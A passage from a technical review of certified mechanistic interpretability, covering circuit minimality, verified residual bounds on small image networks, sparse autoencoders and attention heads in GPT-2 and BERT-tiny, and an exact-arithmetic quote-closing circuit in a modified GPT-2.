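The full network is only quasi-minimal because v₆ can go. In the second example, removing v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves v₁, which is correct. The pair v₂ and v₄ cannot shrink any further, yet v₁ does the same job with one node. (The paper's own example of a circuit that is quasi-minimal and nothing more is v₁ to v₅. This is a mistake, since removing any one of those five changes the output, which makes the circuit locally minimal as well.)

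Stronger notions of minimality take more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit among n components with about log n checks. The greedy search takes n checks and is guaranteed only to pass through a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating it until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take on the order of n² checks.

### When a larger circuit does worse

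Adding a component can break a valid circuit. In the XOR network, v₁ alone computes x₂, but v₁ and v₂ together compute x₁ XOR x₂. Hadad and colleagues also give an example with ordinary neurons, in which three hidden units compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is x. Keeping only the third unit still gives x. Adding back the first, without the second to cancel it, doubles the output for positive x.

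If the greedy search requires exact agreement for x between 0 and 1, it keeps all three of this network's hidden units, although one would be enough. This happens because removing any single unit changes the output to 0 or 2x.

This cannot happen if the test for validity is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes after gaining components. A component that can't be removed from a larger circuit then can't be removed from a smaller one either, so a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both input robustness and patching robustness, the region that supplies the patches contains the input region, and the network's reachable activations are closed under concatenation.

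The proof uses the fact that a circuit that passes the combined test tolerates any set of values its missing components could take from a single image in the region. When one of these components returns, it responds to the input z, while the components still missing take their values from another image, z′. The test may not have covered this mixture of values. Closure under concatenation requires that any such mixture also arises from some single image in the region, so the circuit has already passed with those values.

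Hardly any network can satisfy that requirement. The three-neuron network bounded by hand earlier fails it because its first two neurons can each reach 2, but never on the same input. The requirement is even harder to meet with more layers, because the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. If every first-layer pattern has to be compatible with every second-layer pattern, the second layer must produce the same activations on every image in the region. All four networks in the experiments have several layers that respond to the image, so the theorem almost certainly does not cover them, and the study does not check the condition. The claim of subset-minimality depends on monotonicity, but the proved residual bounds hold without it.

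A stricter test that let each missing component take any value in its IBP interval, independently of the others, would be monotonic without this condition. A component returned to the circuit would always compute a value inside its interval, so the circuit would already have passed with that value. But the test would include combinations of values that no image produces, so the certified circuits would probably be larger.

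Hadad and colleagues also estimate how small a circuit could be, using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks the bound. If removing component a breaks it, and removing b and c together breaks it, then every valid circuit must include a and at least one of b and c. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is therefore a lower limit on circuit size. This reasoning also depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, which would imply that every circuit must include all five nodes, although v₁ alone is enough. They tried the method on 50 MNIST images with blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. No greedy circuit was smaller than the estimate, and some matched it.

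### Results on four networks

The experiments use four small networks from the verification literature. The MNIST network has 34 neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10, and correctly classifies 95.2% of test images of handwritten digits. The other three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image to detect local patterns. One sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and another sorts German traffic signs (GTSRB) into 43. The third, TaxiNet, predicts a number for steering a taxiing aircraft from synthetic runway images. For these three, the search removes whole filters.

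Each circuit covers three images, and the researchers searched for at least 100 circuits per network. They compared the certified search with a sampled one, which runs the same greedy procedure but measures the error only on the three images. Both searches patched with zeros. The researchers then used the verifier to test whether the sampled circuits were robust over the balls.

| Network | Components | ε | δ | Sampled: mean size | Sampled: robust | Certified: mean size | Certified: search time |
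|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust, because the search accepts only robust circuits. They are 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones. The sampled search took under a second, while the certified one averaged 18 to 41 seconds per component. The percentages exclude sampled circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were 5% of cases for TaxiNet and under 2% for the others.

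On MNIST, a certified circuit is mostly the sampled circuit with some neurons added. At ε = 0.01, it adds 4.1 neurons and omits 0.8 on average. Robustness does not depend on size alone. For one roundabout sign, a certified circuit with 26 filters was robust, while a sampled one with 35 was not.

The percentages for sampled circuits are low partly because the search keeps removing components as long as the error on the three images stays below δ. The error on those images therefore tends to end up close to δ, and a small change to an image can push it over the limit. On TaxiNet, raising δ from 0.5 to 1.2 reduced the share of sampled circuits that were robust from 32.1% to 6.1%, presumably because the higher tolerance let the search remove more filters. On MNIST, however, raising δ from 0.5 to 3 increased the share from 15.6% to 34.0%. One could instead sample with a stricter tolerance, such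 as δ/2, and verify only the finished circuit. The study does not include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the verification during the search is necessary.

For patching robustness, the comparison is with sampled searches that patch with zeros or with averages over 100 training images.

| Network | ε | δ | Zeros: size, robust | Averages: size, robust | Certified: size | Certified: search time |
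|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

Timeouts matter more here, because the percentages exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 cases and 12% of MNIST cases that timed out. The result also depends heavily on ε. On TaxiNet, every circuit found with averages was robust at ε = 0.005, but none was at ε = 0.05.

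### What a certificate covers

Each certificate covers three images and their near copies. Hadad and colleagues describe an image changed by 0.015 per pixel as visually almost indistinguishable from the original. A circuit certified for three pictures of a 7 may therefore fail on a fourth, and the separately certified circuits don't combine into one circuit for recognising that digit.

Certified circuits quickly get larger as the input balls grow. On TaxiNet, doubling ε to 0.01 raises the average circuit size to 7.9 of the 8 filters. On MNIST, raising ε to 0.05 brings the average to 28.8 of 34 neurons. The MNIST search took about 50 seconds per neuron, so many of its checks probably hit the 45-second limit. Some of the extra neurons may be unnecessary and remain only because the verifier failed to prove that they could be removed.

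In the main experiments on classifiers, the tolerance δ limits only the error in the logit for the correct class. The circuit's other logits can take any value, so even a certified circuit can give a different answer from the network. Nine of the 34 MNIST neurons produce logits for the other digits, and removing them has no effect on the measured error. For TaxiNet, which has a single output, δ equals the network's root mean squared error, so the circuit may differ from the network by as much as the network typically differs from the truth.

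Hadad and colleagues also tried two other measures on MNIST. When they required all ten logits to stay within 4.0, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons, and only 6.0% of the sampled circuits were robust. The second measure required the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. The certified circuits then averaged 12.0 neurons, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed. This measure is probably the most useful of the three for explaining a decision, although it ignores the remaining eight classes.

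A less obvious weakness of the patching certificates is that the patched values come from images in a ball around x, the same image the circuit runs on, so they are close to the values the removed components would have had anyway. As the ball's radius ε approaches zero, even an empty circuit passes, because the patches then reproduce the network's own activations on x. One search, with patches from a ball of radius 0.012 and an allowed error of 2.0, did return an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. Patching with activations from a different input tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. A patching certificate with a small ball shows only that the output is insensitive to small changes in the removed components, which may still produce most of the behaviour. The definition allows much larger regions, including ones around images of other classes, but proving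 anything over them would be harder.

The choice of components also limits the explanation. In the CIFAR-10 network, the filters have fewer than 10,000 weights in total, while the dense layer after them has 204,800. The search never removes any part of that layer, so a circuit of 19 filters leaves most of the network's weights unexplained. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) make a related criticism of earlier work on vision circuits, without naming this study, arguing that lists of important neurons or features do not model the connections between them. The definitions of Hadad and colleagues allow circuits made of connections, but their experiments remove only neurons and filters.

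*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that Hadad and colleagues' work and the max-finding proofs both use small models because verification is hard to scale, and that neither supplies a unique true circuit against which to judge other methods.

### The same kind of check inside language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar paired check to single layers of language models. The explanations they check are sparse autoencoders, which approximately reconstruct a vector from the residual stream, and transcoders, which approximate an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers train both to express activations through a small number of active features, then label the features and read the labels as a description of what the model is computing.

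The residual is the difference between the layer's vector and the reconstruction, or between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. Ladner and Althoff bound its largest entry with zonotopes. The autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers, and carrying an error term for each feature through the calculation would take a lot of memory, so they find each feature's input range with plain intervals. This range is exact when the domain is a box, and it is enough to choose the lines that bound each ReLU. They can then multiply the matrices on either side of the ReLU layer into a single 768-by-768 matrix, plus an interval for the error. The verifier subtracts this matrix from the one for the model's own layer, so any linear behaviour they share cancels. Checking one sentence at one layer took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

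The bounds loosen very quickly as the box grows. For the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, the median bound over 200 test sentences was:

| Box radius | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Paraphrasing a sentence moves the activations at this layer by more than the table's largest radius. When Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms or had a model rephrase the sentence, the box around the resulting activations had a median radius of 0.69. These boxes are easier to handle than a uniform box of the same radius because they are narrower in some directions than in others.

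The training method for the retrained autoencoder in the table penalises the size of the verifier's enclosure. This cut the median bound on the paraphrase boxes by about 90%, to roughly 50, and reduced the number of active features on an unaltered sentence from 74 to 14. It also made the reconstruction of unaltered sentences slightly worse and raised the bound at the smallest radius. Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the top 20 throughout the box. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word.

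The verifier explains only part of the large bounds. When Ladner and Althoff searched directly for bad inputs, the errors they found also grew in later layers. In the image experiments, Hadad and colleagues start from a ball of images and use the verifier to carry it through the entire network. Ladner and Althoff instead build a separate box at each layer from the activations of sampled paraphrases, because enclosures carried through the earlier layers become too loose. This leaves the layers unconnected. They propose to connect them by proving that the output of each block always falls inside the box for the next, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 their boxes are still about five times too small for this.

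## Attention heads of BERT-tiny and GPT-2 bounded over input neighbourhoods

Ladner and Althoff used a separate box at each layer of GPT-2. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead try to carry one neighbourhood of inputs through the first few attention layers. Many explanations of transformers start from an attention pattern. For example, a researcher sees that a head attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name on some prompts and concludes that the head detects repeats. The method tests whether such a pattern holds for every input close to the original.

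Closeness is measured between embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input to the first layer. Each entry of each token's vector can move by up to a fixed radius, independently of the others. For an eight-token prompt in GPT-2 small, the domain is a box with 8 × 768 = 6,144 dimensions. The study also covers GPT-2 medium, some synthetic models and BERT-tiny, a two-layer model with 4.4 million parameters that the researchers trained further to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

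### Three properties of an attention pattern

For one head and one query position, the softmax gives weights s₁, …, sₙ that add up to one. The method tries to prove three things about them over the whole box:

- The token with the largest weight stays the same.
- The total weight on a chosen set of tokens, which the study calls evidence mass, stays above a threshold.
- The entropy, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, stays within a computed range. It is zero when one token gets all the attention and ln n when the attention is spread evenly.

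Suppose a verifier has enclosed the attention weights of three tokens in [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3]. Taken independently, these intervals don't prove that the first token has the largest weight, because the first two could tie at 0.5. But the weights sum to 1 and the third is at least 0.1, so if the first is 0.5, the second is at most 0.4. Increasing the first lowers that limit further, so the first always exceeds the second by at least 0.1. The sum constraint also lowers the upper bound on the entropy from 1.08 to 1.04.

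Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't change the smallest possible weight for the first token, which is still 0.5, because 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 already add up to one. This example contradicts the paper's claim that the constraint always raises the minimum evidence mass. More generally, if the intervals come from separate ranges for the scores, softmax can reach the lower end for a single token, so the constraint cannot raise it. The evidence-mass tests on GPT-2's attention layers mostly track a single token.

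Evidence mass can be used to derive a residual bound, although none of the three properties is itself such a bound. Suppose a head is explained as copying one token's value vector, and that token always gets at least a share m of the attention. The head's weighted average then differs from that vector by at most (1 − m) times the largest distance from it to another token's value vector. If that distance is 5 and m is 0.9, the residual is at most 0.5. In those tests, Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2, which would give a bound of 4 and so constrain the head's output very little.

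### Zonotopes with products in them

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presented the first verifier for networks with self-attention. It propagates linear bounds, as CROWN does. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds on softmax and used them to certify more predictions of small image and text classifiers. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) enclosed transformer outputs with zonotopes, which other researchers had first applied to transformers in 2021. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the field as still "at a very early stage". These verifiers bound a model's output, usually to show that its answer doesn't change, whereas Zhang and colleagues bound what happens inside an attention head.

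The method uses constrained polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope loses information when two quantities are multiplied. Suppose one entry of a query is 1 + ε₁ and the matching entry of a key is 1 − ε₁, where the shared error term ε₁ lies in [−1, 1]. Their product is 1 − ε₁², which lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 4]. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent ε₁², so it substitutes a new error term and loses the connection with ε₁. A polynomial zonotope keeps ε₁² and so represents the product exactly. The constrained version also stores equations that the error terms must satisfy, such as attention weights summing to one, and carries them into later steps.

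Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so to prove that a token keeps the largest attention weight, the method only has to show that its score stays above every other score. The scores of tokens i and j share the same query q, so their difference is q · (kⱼ − kᵢ) up to a constant factor, and much of the uncertainty cancels. The constraint that the weights sum to one matters mainly for evidence mass and entropy.

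The method still has to find how large a quadratic polynomial can get as the error terms vary. It bounds each term separately, using the fact that a square lies between 0 and 1. This gives the correct maximum of 1 for 1 − ε₁², but it also gives 1 for ε₁ − ε₁², whose true maximum is 0.25. The bound can therefore be loose even when the representation is exact. Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that computing the worst case of a head's output is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes, even with only two tokens. The problem is easy if the query is fixed.

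LayerNorm is a further complication. BERT-tiny applies it after attention, so the scores in its first layer are quadratic in the input. GPT-2 applies it before attention, and the division makes the scores non-polynomial. Zhang and colleagues approximate LayerNorm and add error terms for the difference. They also use the fact that the normalised entries sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d, the length of the vector, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1), or about 27.7 in GPT-2 small, before the learned rescaling. Even a cap this loose helps, since plain IBP through the first layer of BERT-tiny gave intervals about 10¹⁵ wide.

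### One linearisation for all the earlier layers

Multiplying two polynomials with 100 terms each can produce 10,000 terms. The method keeps the largest terms and merges the rest into independent error terms, which adds slack that builds up from layer to layer. On a synthetic model with four layers, this layer-by-layer version certified no top tokens in the last layer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore treat everything before the head as a single function f and linearise it once, at the original input x₀:

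f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + remainder,

where δ is the perturbation and J is the matrix of derivatives at x₀. A column of J describes how one entry of the input moves the vectors of all the tokens. It becomes an error term that all the tokens share, so the cancellation between scores still works. For an eight-token prompt in GPT-2 small, J has 6,144 columns. The method keeps the 128 largest and adds the size of the others to the remainder.

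The error of the linear approximation is at most the radius times the largest change in the derivatives anywhere in the box. Take f(x) = x² around x₀ = 1 with a radius of 0.1. The derivative is 2 at the centre and changes by at most 0.2, so the error is at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is twice its true maximum of 0.01. For a transformer layer, there is no comparably tight formula for the largest change. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by computing the derivatives at 30 sampled points, taking the largest change they find, adding an allowance for variation between the points, and applying a safety factor.

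### What the method certified

The study compares its certified rates with the share of cases that survive an attack, which combines random sampling with a gradient-based search for a perturbation that breaks the property. An attack can miss counterexamples, so this share is an upper limit on how often the property truly holds. For the token with the largest weight, the results were as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

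| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | Survived attack | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

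The samples are small. The first three rows use five sentences each, GPT-2 medium uses three, and layer 2 uses one, with eight query positions per sentence for every head. GPT-2 medium took about 2,700 seconds per sentence, and doubling its radius to 0.001 cut the certified rate to 13.5%, while 83.1% survived attack. For layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the main results give a time of about 22 seconds, but the steps described in the appendix add up to about 220.

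CROWN normally gives tighter bounds than IBP, but it gives looser ones on GPT-2. Each GPT-2 attention score is a sum of 64 products, and CROWN bounds each product separately, which loses any cancellation between them. The IBP baseline first combines the query and key matrices into one, so it keeps that cancellation. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues say that both baselines start from the same linearised enclosure of the earlier layer as their own method. That comparison therefore shows only how well each method handles the last attention step.

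The most interesting result for interpretability concerns the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. It includes duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second occurrence of a name back to the first. The researchers who mapped the circuit put heads 0.1 and 0.10 in this group (the first number is the layer). Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts with a repeated name and tested whether each head's top token at the second occurrence stays the same:

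| Head | Shows the pattern on the original prompt | Certified at 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Two heads with the same label therefore differ greatly in how much disturbance their patterns provably tolerate. This doesn't show that head 0.1 does a different job. A certificate can fail even when the pattern holds, although the layer-0 rates are close enough to the attack results that most failures are probably real. Even when the top token does change, the head's output may stay nearly the same, for example when two tokens get 0.41 and 0.40 of the attention and a tiny disturbance swaps their order.

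A stable attention pattern also doesn't show that a head matters. Zhang and colleagues trained 20 synthetic two-head models on a task that requires attending to a marked token, then removed one head from each. In the model they describe in detail, the head with the more stable attention was not needed. Mean accuracy under attack was 84.5% when they chose the head to remove by its certified stability, and 78.5% when they removed the head with the smaller gradient. The two rules led to different choices in eight of the 20 models. So stability supports the standard account of head 0.10, but in the synthetic model described in detail, the more stable head does little. In that model, IBP's certified rates for the top token and evidence mass were within ten percentage points of the new method's, so IBP, a much simpler verifier, might have led to the same choice.

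### How much of this is proved

Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound. The argument for the top token at layer 0 is fully analytical, but every deeper result depends on the sampled remainder. The derivatives could spike between the 30 sampled points, like the function in the first section, so no fixed safety factor guarantees that the estimate exceeds the true maximum.

The paper gives a valid closed-form bound on the remainder, which it calls a fallback. On the four-layer synthetic model, this bound ranges from 1.15 to 249, while the sampled values range from about 0.005 to 0.22. The paper argues that the sampled values are conservative because they never exceed 1.33% of the closed-form bound, but a remainder known to be below 249 could still be above 0.22. Using the closed-form bound throughout would make the deeper results sound, but would probably leave few or none of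 them certified.

The other supporting evidence is that attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but these tests covered the models' outputs, not their attention patterns. Some of them checked certificates that GPT-2's next token stays the same. Those certificates also rely on sampling to estimate how far the model's final vector can move. In an earlier version with a safety factor of 1.5, the attack changed two predictions that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and found no more failures on the same cases, but tuning the factor to remove known failures doesn't guarantee that there are no others. The larger factor also lowered the certified rate at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

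The attention results also contain contradictions. At layer 0 of GPT-2 small, with a radius of 0.001, the method certified the evidence mass for 95.4% of 480 queries, but only 89.0% survived the attack. A sound method never certifies a query on which an attack succeeds, so at least 31 of these certificates must be wrong, unless the method and the attack were testing different things. At a radius of 0.005 the rates are 85.4% and 44.8%, so by the same reasoning at least 195 certificates are wrong. The paper presents this gap as an advantage of the method over the attack. The entropy ranges have the same problem. At the smaller radius, the average certified range is 0.044 wide, which is narrower than the 0.049 range found by sampling.

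The sampled remainder can't explain this, because layer 0 doesn't use it. A programming error or a mismatch between the two perturbations could. The paper doesn't make clear whether the layer-0 box is before or after LayerNorm. The top-token rates at layer 0 show no such contradiction, but they come from the same experiment, so they deserve less confidence than the theorem behind them.

The sampled remainders may be close to the true values. Ataei linearised single blocks of GPT-2 small and searched for the largest remainder along the direction that matters to a head in the next block. When the perturbation was at most 0.1% of the length of a token's vector, the largest remainder found was within 1.5% of the value predicted by the second derivatives. But proving a bound near that value is hard. Methods such as CROWN bound each operation separately and add up the maxima, although no single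 perturbation reaches them all. For the variance inside LayerNorm, this alone overestimates the second-order term by a factor of 767. For the remainders of whole blocks, the median predicted overestimate was a factor of 140, and CROWN's actual bounds were even looser at those small perturbations.

Ataei's own certificates meet a stricter standard but cover less. They bound how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction when the normalised vectors it reads vary within small balls. The method relies on a numerical solver, whose answers can be slightly too low. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, this happened in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore converts each answer into a bound that holds however inaccurate the solver was, with an allowance for rounding error. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the median excess over the largest output that a search could find, as a multiple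 of the output's range, was:

| Size of perturbation, relative to each token's vector | Ataei | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.083 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 2.17 | 19.2 |

A certificate took a median of 22 seconds per head, while CROWN took at most a few hundredths of a second. No proof connects the balls at different layers, so the certificates for heads beyond the first layer don't show what a change to the prompt would do. Ataei leaves certification through several layers as an open problem.

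### What a small radius says about text

In BERT-tiny's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the two closest embeddings differ by 0.030 in at least one entry, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Zhang and colleagues use radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which are 3–7% of the smallest distance and 1–2% of the median. A box this small contains no sentence except the original, and the researchers could already run the model on that sentence. The study gives no such comparison for GPT-2.

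The certificates are relevant if an attacker can edit the embeddings directly. Failures may also be informative, because a pattern that changes under a perturbation far smaller than any word substitution probably depended on a near-tie. But a success gives little reason to expect the same pattern on another prompt. *The King is Naked* (2021) criticises this kind of neighbourhood more broadly, arguing that robustness in a small ball favours a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space, whereas robustness to language should mean tolerating changes that follow linguistic rules.

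Zhang and colleagues also tested domains built from text. For each of three sets of five equal-length paraphrases, they enclosed the embeddings in a region up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual box. Both heads in BERT-tiny's first layer had passed every test with the usual box, but on the paraphrase sets the certified rate for the top token fell to 43–57% for one head and 0–57% for the other. This test is more demanding, but the five sentences in a set can be checked directly with five runs of the model. The certificate also covers the points between them, few of which correspond to any text. Ladner and Althoff define a wider domain that includes every combination of synonyms for the words in a sentence, but they could not propagate it through GPT-2.

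For a single head, Ataei shows that one can check every combination of listed words exactly, without filling in the space between them. Let sⱼ be the attention score of token j and hⱼ the size of its value in the direction of interest. The head's output in that direction is Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ), which exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Once the query's word is fixed, each term of this sum depends on only one other word, so the worst choice for each position can be found separately. Repeating this for every candidate query and narrowing down λ gives the exact worst case. With 20 positions and ten candidate words for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences but only 1,900 query-key pairs to score. The method needs each vector to depend on only one word, which holds at layer 0 of GPT-2 but not at later layers, where attention has already mixed the words. Ataei's experiments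 use balls rather than word lists.

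## A quote-closing circuit in a modified GPT-2, checked in exact arithmetic

Softmax, LayerNorm and products of activations account for much of the slack in the attention-head bounds. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) avoids that slack by replacing or removing these operations in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, then examines how the modified model closes quotations. Given a prompt with an open quotation mark, the model has to predict whether a single or a double mark comes next. The final circuit is simple enough to compute in exact fractions, so no over-approximation is needed, but the theorem applies to the modified model rather than the original.

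### Four properties

The specification is a short program P that returns the correct closing mark. The circuit is a set of edges between the model's components, with the contribution of every deleted edge set to zero. Its decision is whichever of the two quotation marks has the higher logit. For a finite list of prompts D, Somani sets out to prove four properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit's decision matches P on every prompt in D.
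- **Invariance:** prompts in D that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task get the same decision.
- **Edge necessity:** for every edge, there is a prompt in D on which deleting that edge changes the decision.
- **Robustness:** the decision stays the same if every entry of the final residual-stream vector moves by up to ε.

Equivalence is weaker than a residual bound on logits, and it ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

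Somani first tried this on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The transformer had two tasks, closing quotes and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, searched for inputs that violated a property. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds. All four properties held for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six.

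### Rebuilding the model

Solvers for linear arithmetic cannot represent the exponentials in softmax, so Somani uses sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every attention score and replaces negative results with zero, using the number that makes the weights add up to one. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the number is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The formula stays linear as long as the same tokens keep a positive weight. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) had already replaced softmax with sparsemax in a network that allocates goods in auctions. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) did the same in small transformers that predict when a car will leave its lane. Its exact encoding still contained quadratic constraints, because attention multiplies variables together.

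GPT-2's MLP blocks use a smooth function called GELU. Somani replaces it with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant α.

LayerNorm was harder to replace. Somani designed a piecewise-linear substitute, but for a small model retrained with it, the verifier returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs on each task, even at ε = 0.001. The perturbations could cross from one linear piece to another, and the proof method handled only one piece at a time. No perturbation was found that changed a decision. A small model without normalisation passed at every radius tested, up to 0.01.

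For the large model, Somani therefore removed LayerNorm after training, following the method in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025). Their method replaces the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. The remaining operation is linear apart from an added constant, so it can be merged into the next weight matrix. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they remove one at a time and train the model in between.

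*Robustness Verification for Transformers* had already shown that classifiers trained from scratch are easier to verify when layer normalization doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, removing the division raised the average certified radius in Euclidean distance from 0.019 to 0.483, while accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%.

Somani's model had 25 LayerNorms, and removing them raised its loss on web text by 0.0087. Sparsemax and the later replacement of two attention heads cost more, while LeakyReLU had almost no effect:

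| Model | Loss on web text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, trained by Somani | 3.1340 |
| With sparsemax | 3.1973 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 |
| Same, LayerNorm removed | 3.2056 |
| Same, with two attention heads replaced by programs | 3.2414 |

From the first row to the last, the loss rises by 0.107, which raises perplexity by about 11%. These are averages, which can hide bad failures. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, the median loss on The Pile, a varied text collection, rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. But the mean rose from 2.44 to 130, because the new model was extremely overconfident on a handful of samples.

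### The robustness radius

Without a final LayerNorm, each logit is a linear function of the final residual-stream vector r. The logit of token t is uₜ · r + bₜ, where uₜ is the token's column in the model's last matrix (its unembedding vector) and bₜ is a constant. If y is the circuit's choice and t the alternative, y leads by

m = (u_y − uₜ) · r + b_y − bₜ.

Adding a perturbation η to r changes the lead by (u_y − uₜ) · η. If each entry of η can be anything from −ε to ε, the worst choice gives every entry the full size ε and the sign opposite to the matching entry of u_y − uₜ. The lead then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries, which is the L1 norm ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁. The decision is therefore safe exactly when ε is below

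ρ = m / ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁.

In a small example, the residual stream is r = (0.3, 0.1, −0.2) and there are no added constants. The unembedding vectors are (0.5, −1, 0.2) for the single quote and (−0.5, 0, 0.7) for the double quote. Their difference is (1, −1, −0.5), with an L1 norm of 2.5. The single quote leads by 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the radius is 0.3/2.5 = 0.12. Moving each entry of r by 0.12 in the direction that reduces the lead gives (0.18, 0.22, −0.08), where the lead is exactly zero.

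Bounding the two logits separately would certify a radius of only 0.3/(1.7 + 1.2), or about 0.103.

### Sparse circuits that were almost exact

Somani first hoped to find a small, already exact circuit in the large model. An early attempt seemed to succeed on 128 prompts, but these were 16 prompts repeated eight times. In each later search, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on a fresh set. Prompts from a failed test went into the next search.

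| Prompts used in the search | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The quote circuit in the last row had 17 edges and failed on one prompt. The bracket circuit was finally exact, but it had grown to 340 edges, and its 158 nodes included all 144 attention heads and every MLP block, plus the embedding and the output. The search had removed edges but no nodes, so the circuit did little to localise the behaviour.

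Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference probably comes more from how this model learned them than from their difficulty. Somani concludes that finding a sparse circuit and finding an exact one are different goals. A circuit that is right on 255 of 256 new prompts may summarize the model well, but the claim that it works on every prompt is false. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found similarly concentrated failures in a published circuit for completing Python documentation. In seven of its ten worst cases, the patched activations came from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the text it was completing.

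### Installing a program

After the third round, Somani stopped looking for a circuit that would pass on fresh prompts and defined the domain as that round's 1,280 quote prompts, 640 for each kind of quotation mark, with none held out.

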